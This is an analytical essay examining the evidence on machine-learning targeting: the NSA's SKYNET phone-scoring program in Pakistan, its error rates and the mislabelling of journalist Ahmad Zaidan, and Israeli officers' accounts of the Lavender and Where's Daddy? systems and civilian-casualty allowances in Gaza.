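Hayden's remark is strong evidence that metadata contributed to killings, because he had led both the NSA and the CIA and had nothing obvious to gain by saying so. But "based on" could mean that officials used metadata to find people they had already chosen, or to help choose them. Hayden also left the CIA before the NSA prepared its slides on scoring phone users by machine, so his remark is not evidence about the scoring.

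### How SKYNET scored phones

The Intercept (2015) published two NSA presentations from Snowden's files about a program called SKYNET. The NSA used it to look for couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The CIA had found Osama bin Laden's house partly by tracking one such courier's phone.

According to the broader presentation, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the NSA was acquiring bulk call records from Pakistan's major phone companies, though the slides do not explain how. Its analysts wanted to know who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who else was nearby. They were also interested in phones that only received calls, phones whose owners often switched them off or swapped SIM cards, and people who made overnight trips or visited airports. The taxi driver in the earlier example and many salesmen would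 have matched several of these descriptions.

The other presentation, dated 5 June 2012 and also in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), reports an experiment in machine learning. The analysts began with the about 55 million phone identifiers that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They described each with 80 measurements of how its user travelled and made calls. They used seven pairs of phone and SIM numbers belonging to known couriers as examples of the people they wanted to find.

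The first method averaged the known couriers' features and looked for phones close to that average. To catch half the couriers, it also had to mark 20 per cent of ordinary phones, which would have been 11 million phones across the whole data set.

They then tried a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone has used more than 20 masts in a month, and then whether it receives far more calls than it makes. The software builds each tree from a different random sample of the examples, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The share of trees that classify a phone as a courier's can serve as that phone's score.

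To test the forest, the analysts hid each of the seven courier pairs in turn, trained the program on the other six and on 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the hidden pair scored. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to couriers. When they set the cut-off low enough to catch half the couriers, the program wrongly marked 0.18 per cent of the random phones.

The analysts then looked for more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier", extracting the mobile numbers and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. With these numbers in the training data, the error rate fell to 0.008 per cent. But the analysts had picked the new examples partly for how they travelled, so the program was also learning the analysts' own idea of how a courier travels. The results table in the NSA's *SKYNET* also shows that the hidden couriers ranked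 slightly lower, on average, than they had before the change.

Both error rates depend on very few cases. Half of seven couriers is three or four, so each rate is roughly the share of random phones that scored higher than the courier with the fourth-highest score. That was 180 of 100,000 phones in the first test and eight in the second. If that courier had travelled a little less, either rate could have been quite different.

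Patrick Ball, the director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made a harsher criticism. He told Ars Technica that if the NSA had trained and tested the program on the same records, its assessment was "completely bullshit", according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). The slides show that the analysts avoided this problem for the couriers by hiding each one from the program before testing. It is unclear from the slides whether the 100,000 random phones in the training data were also used in the test. If they were, the program had already been trained to treat those phones as innocent, and its true error rate would be higher. Ball also said there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and the slides contain no evidence to the contrary.

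### The arithmetic

The base-rate problem is much worse here than in the earlier example of a region with a million phone users, because couriers are so rare. If the false-positive rates held for all 55 million identifiers, the program would wrongly mark about 99,000 at a rate of 0.18 per cent and about 4,400 at 0.008 per cent. Precision also depends on the number of real couriers, which the slides do not give, so the table shows results for three assumed numbers. All three assume that the program finds half the couriers, as it did in the test.

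| Assumed couriers | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

If there were 1,000 couriers, 99.5% of the phones marked at the higher error rate would belong to people who were not couriers, compared with 90% at the lower rate.

Press reports confused the totals. Nextgov described the 55 million as people and gave the figure alongside Pakistan's population of 182 million. The 55 million were identifiers, and a man with 16 SIM cards could appear among them 16 times. The 99,000 wrongly marked phones would therefore belong to fewer than 99,000 people. The NSA did not score Pakistan's whole population, so the lower rate should not be applied to all 182 million people, which would give about 14,600 false positives.

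The slides show the analysts ranking all 55 million identifiers and looking at the top few hundred. The NSA may never have produced a list of 99,000 phones, or even of 4,400, because those totals assume that it would mark every phone above the cut-off that caught half the couriers. Of the 500 highest-ranked identifiers, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one, on average, in a random 500. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track", though they called the results preliminary.

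This is decent evidence that the program could find phones like those the NSA was already watching, but it doesn't show that the program could find couriers. If the analysts calculated their random comparison from the same 55 million, the NSA was already watching about 70,000 Pakistani identifiers, most of which cannot have belonged to al-Qaeda's couriers. The visible part of the list includes supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The other 479 identifiers in the top 500 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to people who travelled a lot for work.

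### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide names Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as the probable owner of the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The slide includes his photograph and terrorist watchlist number, calls him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera.

Zaidan denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his recorded messages, which would explain why his travel and calls resembled a courier's. Files from bin Laden's house support his denial, since people do not usually write about a fellow member the way bin Laden wrote about him. In an August 2010 letter about a documentary Zaidan was planning, bin Laden told his deputies to stay out of the details of how it was run and said he did not want his family interviewed. Bin Laden had also worried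 that the Americans might be tracking Zaidan without Zaidan's knowledge.

SKYNET does not seem to have put him on the watchlist. He already had a watchlist number, so his label probably came from an earlier file, and the NSA has not explained why he was labelled. The analysts used him as an example of how well the program worked. It had found a man who moved like a courier, but they took the resemblance as support for a label that was probably wrong. If anyone later counted him as a confirmed success, the mistake would have made the program look more accurate.

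In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan said that he had published his interviews openly and that American officials could have asked him about them. He also feared that someone else might kill him and let the United States take the blame.

Zaidan later sued the US government along with Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five explosions in Syria in 2016. Both men believed they were on the "Kill List", the popular name for the list of people the government has approved for killing or capture. In June 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed Zaidan's claim in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The court rejected the government's argument that he could not rely on a leaked secret document. But it found that his argument depended on everyone on the SKYNET list also being on the Kill List, "for which there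 is no evidence of fact or logic". He had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone on the SKYNET list.

The decision does not establish that the two lists were separate, because the court considered only whether Zaidan's complaint was plausible, and the government did not have to disclose how it used SKYNET. The court did let Kareem's constitutional claims proceed, because the attacks made it plausible that someone was targeting him (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion*, 2018). An appeals court dismissed his case in January 2021, also for lack of standing (Klehm, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*, 2021).

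### From a score to a strike

In February 2016 Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might have led to thousands of wrongful deaths. Martin Robbins replied in the *Guardian* that no document tied a SKYNET score to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* discussed both articles and said the program was unlikely to have chosen targets by itself. It described metadata analysis as probably one of several sources that analysts and commanders used.

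Robbins was right about the documents. Neither SKYNET presentation mentions a strike, and one includes a "Human in the loop" who reads the travel reports and sets priorities, although it does not indicate how carefully. The program's purpose also counts against the idea of automatic killing. It was meant to find couriers, and a courier has to be alive to lead his pursuers to the person he works for, as bin Laden's courier did.

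It is very hard to believe that SKYNET caused thousands of wrongful deaths. By the official count, American strikes outside active war zones killed fewer than 2,700 people between 2009 and 2015, in Pakistan and all other countries combined. Almost all of them would have had to die because of a courier score, including those killed before the 2012 experiment. The official count may be too low, but it would have to be far too low to make the claim plausible.

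SKYNET could still have played a smaller role. The former drone operator said that NSA mass surveillance produced the "baseball cards" on suspects. A high SKYNET score could have prompted an analyst to open a file on someone, and analysts could then have added other evidence, good or bad, until the file supported a strike. Nobody has presented such a file. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's detailed questions about how it used information on the people SKYNET identified.

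Even a correct score would not have settled whether the Americans could lawfully kill someone. Just Security points out that membership of a suspect network does not by itself make a person a lawful target, and that the usual test, direct participation in hostilities, depends largely on what the person does. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual at the time rejected this as a binding rule and told commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had. The difference matters because a phone marked by a program with 10 per cent precision would leave a great deal of doubt.

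The evidence therefore supports a narrower story than Ars Technica suggested. The NSA scored tens of millions of Pakistani phone identifiers by machine and ranked a journalist near the top. At the published error rates, most of the phones flagged would probably have belonged to people who were not couriers. Separately, the military killed people by tracking their phones. A link between the scoring and these killings is reasonable to suspect but unproven.

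### Camera operators and technicians

None of the former drone programme members who have spoken publicly under their own names is known to have worked on SKYNET. Most of them operated cameras or maintained equipment.

Brandon Bryant spent six years as a sensor operator, the crew member who controls a drone's camera. The Intercept cited him in 2014 to support the anonymous operator's account, but he could support only a few points. He had noticed that targets were getting better at changing phones and SIM cards, but he did not know where his crew's intelligence came from. "If the NSA did work with us, like, I have no clue," he said.

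When Bryant left his squadron in 2011, the Air Force credited it with killing 1,626 enemies. He can confirm that the squadron was credited with this total, but from the camera seat he could not have known how many of the dead were enemies. He also blamed himself for the death of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born cleric whom the United States killed in Yemen in September 2011. Bryant had left that April, while the squadron was helping search for Awlaki. He can therefore testify about the search, and about being told that the president wanted Awlaki dead, but not about the strike.

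In November 2015 Bryant and three other veterans, Michael Haas, Stephen Lewis and Cian Westmoreland, wrote an open letter to President Obama. Common Dreams' *Former Drone Pilots to Obama* (2015) printed their ranks, jobs and units, so others could check their identities. Haas and Lewis, like Bryant, had been sensor operators. According to DW's *Former US drone operators say strikes fuel 'IS'* (2015), the group said that drone strikes were increasing hatred of the West and that psychological trauma led many operators to abuse drugs or alcohol. They were well placed to know about their colleagues' drinking, but a camera operator in the United States has no particular knowledge of why people join Islamic State.

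Lisa Ling, a former technical sergeant, worked on the computer network that carries drone video and other data to analysts. She learned from her job how many people and places the network connected, but she would not have known from that work alone whether the man in a particular video was a militant. She later appeared in the 2016 documentary *National Bird*.

Westmoreland, a radio technician with an air control squadron, was even less directly involved in the strikes. Democracy Now!'s *Air Force Whistleblowers Risk Prosecution to Warn Drone War Kills Civilians* (2015) reports that he helped build a station in Afghanistan that relayed drone data. He knew at first hand that the station existed and that drone operations used it. He could also have known when it was working and which units depended on it, which villagers near a strike could not have found out.

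In Democracy Now!'s *2 Air Force Vets Speak Out for First Time* (2015), Westmoreland said of the dead that "it wasn't all enemies. It was civilians, as well." He explained that anybody in the Air Force knows air strikes often cause collateral damage. He was almost certainly right, since even the official figures include civilians. But he was reporting what people in the service generally understood, and he could not have learned from his own work who had died in any particular strike or why they were chosen.

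## How Israeli officers' accounts were gathered and published

Some of the Israelis who have described targeting in Gaza are officers who helped produce the target lists. They were closer to the choice of whom to kill than the American camera operators and technicians were, but the public knows far less about who they are. The three main disclosures (the 2023 report on The Gospel, the 2024 report on Lavender and the 2026 documentary *NAZA*) do not name them.

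The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote both reports for +972 Magazine and Local Call, and directed the film with Rachel Szor. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *+972 and Local Call* describes +972 as a nonprofit magazine run by Palestinian and Israeli journalists, with six full-time staff. Its editor, Ghousoon Bisharat, said that Palestinian journalists and editors had taken part in all the investigations. She also described the magazine as committed to "clear and uncompromising political principles", so readers who distrust its politics will want evidence from other sources.

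### The Gospel and Lavender reports

For the report on The Gospel, Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, including people from military intelligence and the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza. He also used Palestinian accounts, records from Gaza and the army's public statements. Israel had fought several earlier campaigns in Gaza, so a former officer might know the system and the old rules well but know about the new war only from colleagues.

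Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on a narrower group of witnesses, six intelligence officers who had all served in the current war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. He refers to them by initials. All six said that Lavender had played a central part in the bombing. But the article's best-known detail, that an officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, came from only one of the six, who was describing his or her own routine.

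The two outlets shared the six accounts with the *Guardian*, which published its own article on the same day, so both articles are based on the same interviews.

Abraham had one source that didn't depend on the six officers, a 2021 book published in English under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." The author proposed a machine that could produce thousands of targets during a war, and complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving them. Abraham reported that he had confirmed the author was the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The book is publicly available and is good evidence that a senior officer wanted such a system two years before the war, though it isn't evidence of how officers used one in 2023.

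### The film

Over about three years, Abraham and Szor interviewed 24 soldiers for *NAZA*, at night, on rooftops in Tel Aviv. According to Abraham and Szor, all had played an active part in the war, and most were intelligence officers who had worked at screens, mainly in prestigious units. ICS Film's *Venice 2026 review* (2026) also mentions drone operators and people who had served on the ground. In their notes for the Venice festival, Abraham and Szor said that the interviewees had both designed and operated the systems. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) calls the interviewees "purported" soldiers of Unit 8200.

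The documentary *NAZA* opened in Venice on 10 September 2026. The Film Verdict, a review site, reported that the festival had added it to the programme at the last minute to give the directors time to disguise the interviewees. The *Guardian* released the film online on 7 December, and it had 70,000 views in the first three hours, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026).

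*NAZA* lasts 80 minutes. Even if it contained only interviews, its 24 witnesses would average three minutes and twenty seconds each, so viewers depend on the directors to have chosen fairly from three years of filming. The witnesses also don't all discuss the same subject, so it would be wrong to describe the film as 24 people's testimony about Lavender. Abraham and Szor's Hebrew website for the film, *נז״א*, lists its subjects as the policy on civilian deaths, the bombing of homes, the use of AI, killings in forbidden zones and supposedly empty neighbourhoods, and the pursuit of Palestinians who had complained about Israel.

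### Why they talked

At a journalism festival in Perugia in April 2025, Abraham said he approached people in the intelligence services by simply phoning them. "I have a good Israeli accent, I'm not threatening, they just talk," he said. But he told Screen Daily, a film trade magazine, that people interviewed for a film took a long time to agree to appear, and that some hesitated for months.

Abraham divided his sources into two groups when he spoke in Perugia. Some had joined or rejoined the intelligence services out of horror at the Hamas massacre, but soon came to believe that they were taking part in atrocities themselves and wanted Israelis to know. The others thought the war justified what they had done and saw no reason to hide it. The interviewees in *NAZA* were similarly divided. The directors say some spoke out of guilt or shame and others from pride in their professional skill.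 Szor told the Reuters journalist Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, that some of the officers describe themselves as left-wing.

These motives would distort testimony in different directions. An officer who feels guilty may describe events in the harshest terms, or may blame the machine and his orders for his own decisions. A proud officer may exaggerate how well the system worked and his unit's importance, but he has little reason to invent anything shameful. An account of a procedure is therefore considerably more credible when it comes from both an ashamed officer and a proud one than when it comes from two ashamed officers. Viewers of *NAZA* can seldom make that comparison, because the directors kept the soldiers' motives in the background, fearing that too much focus on the soldiers' consciences would draw attention away from the people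 the soldiers killed.

The two groups could share one bias. Both have an interest in saying that they followed a policy, because this makes them look less guilty than if they had acted on their own. Abraham was also looking for policies. He said that other Israeli outlets tended to concentrate on the misconduct of individual soldiers, while he and his colleagues were "focused on the protocol itself".

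The sample is also skewed. An officer whose unit checked its targets slowly and rejected many of them had less to report, and perhaps less desire to speak. So even if 20 of the 24 had described a practice, that would not mean that five in six Israeli targeting officers used it.

### How they were hidden

The soldiers feared that Israel would retaliate, so they agreed to take part only if the directors concealed their identities. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that darkness hides their faces and that the directors digitally altered their voices. According to The National's *Naza review* (2026), viewers learn at the start that the interviewees' appearances have also been changed. Within days of the premiere, the army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, asked his top legal officer to study possible action against the filmmakers.

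Anonymity also prevents former colleagues who could contradict the witnesses from identifying them. In the American case, Hale's prosecution put his postings and the documents he printed on the public record, which confirmed much of his story. A trial of one of the Israeli witnesses could do the same, but it would seriously harm the witness.

On 6 December 2026, the day before the film's free release, *Haaretz* published an anonymous opinion piece by one of the interviewees. Its headline translates roughly as "I testified in *NAZA*: I heard about dozens of dead, and then I went to lunch". Abraham and Szor link to it from the film's website. Writing an article let the interviewee choose what to say without Abraham asking the questions. If *Haaretz* confirmed the writer's identity, as a newspaper normally would, a second newsroom can vouch for at least one of the 24.

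### The military censor

Israeli journalists must submit stories about the army to a military censor before publication. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told GIJN that in 2023 the censor blocked 613 articles and interfered with more than 2,700 others. Both figures more than doubled in 2024. The Gospel and Lavender reports appeared during this period, but Rapoport did not cite either as an example, and the censor's effect on them is undocumented.

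Rapoport described how the censor treated another Local Call investigation, about bombs that release lethal gas in Hamas's tunnels. The outlet had great difficulty with the censor when it first published the story in January 2024. After it emerged that the gas had also suffocated Israeli hostages and other media took up the subject, the censor let Local Call print a much more detailed version. Rapoport thought self-censorship did more damage than the censor's cuts. "There are so many things we don't even investigate," he said, because the journalists know they could not publish the results.

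When a report leaves out the date of a strike or the name of a unit, the journalist may have been protecting a source or the censor may have removed it, and readers usually can't tell which. The censor's clearance also doesn't show that a story is true, because the censor's job is to stop the publication of secrets and doesn't include correcting mistakes.

### The *Guardian*'s checks

The *Guardian* co-produced *NAZA* and has defended it repeatedly. In a statement reported by Europa Press' *'The Guardian', coproductor de 'NAZA', critica la "respuesta autoritaria" de Israel* (2026), it said that the testimony was true and came from more than three years of investigative journalism. On 1 October 2026 Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל* ("After the IDF's response") reported a fuller response, in which the *Guardian* said that the investigation rested on classified documents and more than 100 sources,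 and that it was false to call the 24 interviewees junior officers. i24NEWS reported in December that, according to the newspaper, some of them had worked at several stages of the process, including the final approval of strikes. The *Guardian* said it had compared their testimony with the leaked documents, investigations of individual strikes and accounts from other confidential sources.

The documents are potentially the best of these checks because they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. A written order could establish how many civilian deaths a commander was allowed to accept, but a technical manual could confirm that a program existed without showing whether officers checked its suggestions for 20 seconds or for an hour. Investigations of individual strikes can test a witness's account of a strike that outsiders can identify, but they are little help in testing general statements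 about what usually happened.

The figure of more than 100 sources is less informative than it sounds, because it may include the 24 people in the film, and some of the others may have known about only one of the film's subjects. The strength of a claim depends on how many people knew about the matter at first hand, so it is more useful to know that the directors told Screen Daily they had checked every allegation "multiple times with multiple individuals". The *Guardian* could tell readers more than the total does by giving the number of first-hand sources for each of the film's main claims and saying whether a document supported it. This would be unlikely to expose anybody.

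The *Guardian* helped make the film and had worked with Abraham on the earlier reports, so it is not an outside check on the witnesses. Its reputation would suffer badly if they turned out to be impostors, which gave it a strong reason to vet them before the premiere and gives it an equally strong reason to stand by them now.

Some Israeli commentators have objected to how the testimony was checked rather than to the sources' anonymity. The Jerusalem Post ran an opinion article headlined *NAZA's anonymous sources aren't the problem, but its cross-checking is*. The journalist Raviv Drucker wrote that the film had shaken him, but he criticised it for leaving out details that would allow anyone to verify the testimony, according to Arutz Sheva's *רביב דרוקר צפה בסרט שעורר סערה* (2026). He has a point, but the details that would help most are also the most dangerous to give. The date and address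 of a strike would help a reporter look for the family in the casualty lists, but would also let the army look up who had been on duty.

### What readers can check

Readers can check a fair amount without knowing who the witnesses are. Abraham and Szor work under their own names and are accountable for what they publish. Readers can buy the 2021 book. Both reports are dated, so readers can see which claims were already public before a later witness repeated them. They can also check some of the patterns the witnesses describe against casualty records.

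Viewers have to trust that each of the 24 witnesses served in the army and held the post the directors describe, that the documents are genuine, and that the editing did not change anyone's meaning. The day after the premiere, the IDF, the Israeli army, objected that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served at all. The public cannot verify this, but the army can compare what the witnesses say about its rules with the rules themselves, whoever the witnesses are. According to Europa Press, Zamir also ordered an inquiry into whether classified information had leaked to the filmmakers. He probably would not have done so if he had been sure that all the witnesses were impostors.

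### Counting the witnesses

The Gospel and Lavender reports cite seven and six witnesses, and the film *NAZA* cites 24. Some of these witnesses are probably the same people, so the total could be as low as 24 rather than 37. Abraham and Szor write that some of the testimony in *NAZA* was so urgent that they published it almost immediately in news reports. Many of the film's revelations came out this way in the months after the Hamas attack, when the Gospel and Lavender reports appeared. If an officer spoke about Lavender in 2024 and again in the film, he should be counted as one witness, even if his accounts are consistent.

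Agreement among witnesses is stronger evidence when they do not share a source. Suppose, to use an invented number, that an officer is three times as likely to describe a rule that existed as one that did not. One such officer's account triples the odds that the rule existed. Accounts from six officers who each learned of it separately multiply the odds by 729 (three to the sixth power). If five of the six are repeating what the first told them, all six accounts together still only triple the odds. The real witnesses must fall somewhere between these two cases, and nobody outside the investigation can say where.

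When several officers got their information from the same source, their agreement is better evidence for some claims than for others. If a commander tells six officers that they may accept a certain number of civilian deaths in each strike, all six are first-hand witnesses to the order, but if he tells them that the machine is right nine times in ten, they can only testify that he said so. Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent, and their agreement is weak evidence for that figure unless some of them had seen the test it came from.

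The published reports may have become a common source for later witnesses. After April 2024 any Israeli officer could read about Lavender, and one who spoke to Abraham later may have picked up terms, or even figures, from the press. Statements made before publication, and details that had never appeared in print, are therefore stronger evidence. Abraham's knowledge of the earlier accounts helped him spot contradictions and invented stories, but it could also have led him to ask questions that steered new witnesses towards a story he already believed.

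Matching accounts are most persuasive when they come from people who did different jobs. An intelligence officer who listened to a family's phones knew who was in the house, and an officer who approved the strike knew how many deaths the army had accepted in advance. Neither could easily have learned from his own work what the other knew. If their accounts fit together, and neither had read the other's in a newspaper, the procedure was probably much as they describe it, at least where they served. Their agreement could not establish how many other units followed the procedure or how many people it killed.

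## What the officers said about Lavender and related systems

According to the six officers in Abraham's 2024 report, the targeting procedure began with a change of policy. In earlier wars, the Israeli army used the term "human target" only for a senior militant whom its lawyers allowed it to kill at home, even with civilians around him. An officer first had to "incriminate" him by cross-checking the evidence of his rank, finding his address and phone, and establishing when he was home. Sources in the *Guardian*'s *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) said a legal adviser then signed off on the decision. The lists held a few dozen names, so staff could do all this by hand.

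After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. It now had tens of thousands of possible targets and did not know who most of them were. B., a senior officer, said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war. The army used Lavender to find them.

### Scores and thresholds

Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ), a smaller armed group. The program identified characteristics these people shared and searched for them in everyone else. It then gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

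Outsiders know very little about which characteristics counted. Abraham mentions sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, but these examples come from the 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander, which does not name Lavender. The *Guardian* pointed out that the officers' accounts did not include the specific kinds of data used in training. If Lavender did use changes of phone and address, they would have become much less informative once the bombing started, because a large part of the population had left home and, according to one officer, Palestinians change phones all the time in a war.

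Abraham obtained the video and slides of a private 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University that supports the general description. The speaker, "Col. Yoav", headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. He described a machine that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said the army had used it to find commanders of Hamas missile squads during the May 2021 fighting. His staff ranked the results and set a threshold for attack. He did not call the machine Lavender, and he insisted that people made the final decisions.

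Someone had to choose a threshold to turn the scores into a list of targets. B. said that on days when officers ran out of people with high enough scores, they attacked people with lower ones because their superiors were shouting at them for more targets. When the threshold was lowered, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought these people helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

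Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. B. described this as the peak and said that the number changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar".

The developers had also defined the category loosely. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defence workers. He objected that this trained the program to select people who communicated like civilians. Because the error was in the training data, it could occur without anyone lowering the threshold.

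### What "90 per cent accurate" meant

For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and concluded that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The *Guardian* attributes the sampling to Unit 8200, which had built Lavender. Abraham's sources said that from then on officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the program had chosen anyone, and were essentially told to treat its output as an order.

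If the officers described the test correctly, the 90 per cent is a precision figure, which applies to the people marked, whereas SKYNET's error rates applied to the general population. A 10 per cent error rate among the 37,000 people marked would mean that about 3,700 were misidentified. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, similarly infers that the army may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas. Sampling error alone would not change this much. With a sample of 300, the true error rate would probably be between 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people.

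The definition of an error matters more. In the reported test, checkers judged whether a person was affiliated with Hamas, but B. described the errors as people outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a clerk in one of its ministries might count as correct under the first definition and as an error under the second. Another officer asked whether the label covered a man who helped Hamas without a salary, or one who had left it. The checkers had to decide such cases, and nobody has published how they did. It is also unclear what evidence they used. If they relied on the same phone records as the program, they could have repeated its error when a phone was linked to the wrong man.

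The 90 per cent accuracy figure also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff took the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sample came from a list of 20,000 people and was 90 per cent accurate. If a lower threshold later added 17,000 people, of whom only 70 per cent were militants, the longer list would contain 7,100 mistakes (2,000 plus 5,100), nearly twice as many as the usual calculation gives.

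There is some reason to suspect this happened. Before the war, according to the *Guardian*, American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Ninety per cent of 37,000 is 33,300, so even if Lavender had found all of 30,000 Hamas fighters, it would also have needed to find 3,300 members of PIJ to be right that often. This is possible, because the estimates were rough and PIJ had its own fighters. But Lavender could then have missed very few people, even though most of them were juniors whom Israel had not been tracking. More likely, either the 90 per cent applied to a shorter list or the checkers used a broad definition of a Hamas operative.

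### Twenty seconds

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, got through dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked whether the target was a man, which he could usually tell from a voice. The military wings of Hamas and PIJ have no women, so a woman's voice suggested that Lavender had made a mistake. According to Abraham's sources, checking the target's sex was the only identity check the army required before it bombed the home of a junior suspect.

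Listening for a man's voice could catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said that cases of the second kind made up most of Lavender's mistakes. Listening for a full minute would not have caught them.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, a hundred officers could finish in a little over nine weeks. A proper check was possible, but much too slow for commanders who wanted new targets every day. One of the six defended the 20-second check for this reason. He thought a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but that with juniors the army had to accept the machine's margin of error.

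The 206-hour figure is only the product of two reported numbers. No witness said that officers had reviewed all 37,000 names, or that every officer worked at B.'s speed. B. also said that permission to bomb still depended on examining the likely harm to civilians, which the 20 seconds did not include.

The army carried out fewer than 37,000 strikes on the people on the list. Gaza's health ministry had recorded only about 33,000 deaths after six months of war. A., another of the officers, gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians. If every recorded death had occurred in a strike that killed everyone in such a house, there would have been about 3,000 strikes. The army also never attacked some of the 3,700 people whom Lavender may have marked wrongly. When it did attack one, it could kill his whole household, so deaths from these mistakes could be lower or higher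 than 3,700.

### Following a man home

Officers next entered marked men into tracking programs. Almost everyone in Gaza had a family home, and the army's surveillance systems could automatically link people to their homes. "Where's Daddy?" was one of several programs that followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them went home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. A. said the army bombed suspects at home as a first option because it was much easier than catching them during military activity.

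The tracking lists began with several thousand people, who were members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One officer said that within a few weeks the army was tracking everybody Lavender had marked, including some minors. Relatively junior officers could decide whom to add. One of them told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 new targets entirely on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. He said this made sense to him that day but later seemed like a serious decision.

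An alert from Where's Daddy? was accurate only while the target stayed in the house. In an account that Green Social Thought reprinted from Abraham's report, an officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. He had taken his family elsewhere by then, but two other families with children were in the building. Three of the officers said they had witnessed a strike on a family home when the intended target was absent. In each case, Lavender could have identified the man correctly and Where's Daddy? could have sent the alert for the right house, but the mistake was to act on the alert later without checking that he was still there.

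### The number of civilians allowed

The army set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could be expected to kill. The witnesses remembered different numbers.

| Target | Civilian deaths allowed | Time | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior militant | 15 | First week of the war | B. |
| Junior militant | 5, later raised again | After the first week | B. |
| Junior militant | Up to 20, later lowered | Most of the witness's service | A. |
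| Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander | About 300 | 17 October 2023 | Unnamed officer |
| Wisam Farhat, a battalion commander | Over 100 | 2 December 2023 | B. |

B.'s figure for Farhat is the number of deaths he said officers expected, while the other figures are the numbers of deaths the army would permit. The claim about senior commanders was public before the Lavender report. Longreads' *A mass assassination factory* (2023) quotes the earlier investigation of The Gospel, in which sources said the command had knowingly approved the killing of hundreds of civilians to reach one Hamas commander.

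A. said that officers needed no special permission to use the full allowance for junior militants, and that nobody weighed the military value of killing a particular man against the people who would die with him. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the *Guardian* that 15 civilian deaths might occasionally be proportionate but that no army could fix a tolerable number for a whole category of targets. The US was far stricter in its campaign against Islamic State. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said in 2021 that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that low-level commanders typically had a limit of zero.

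An allowance was an upper limit, so it does not show how many people a typical strike killed. Common Dreams (2024) quotes an entrepreneur, Arnaud Bertrand, who calculated that if 20 civilians die for one target, about 95 per cent of the dead are civilians. That is correct for a strike that used the whole allowance, but other strikes would have killed fewer people, and some killed more than the planners had estimated.

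In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a long time finding out who was in a house. This time, according to the officers, software produced the estimates. It used the building's size and a list of residents to work out how many people had lived there before the war, then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five, and some houses came out with a fractional number of people.

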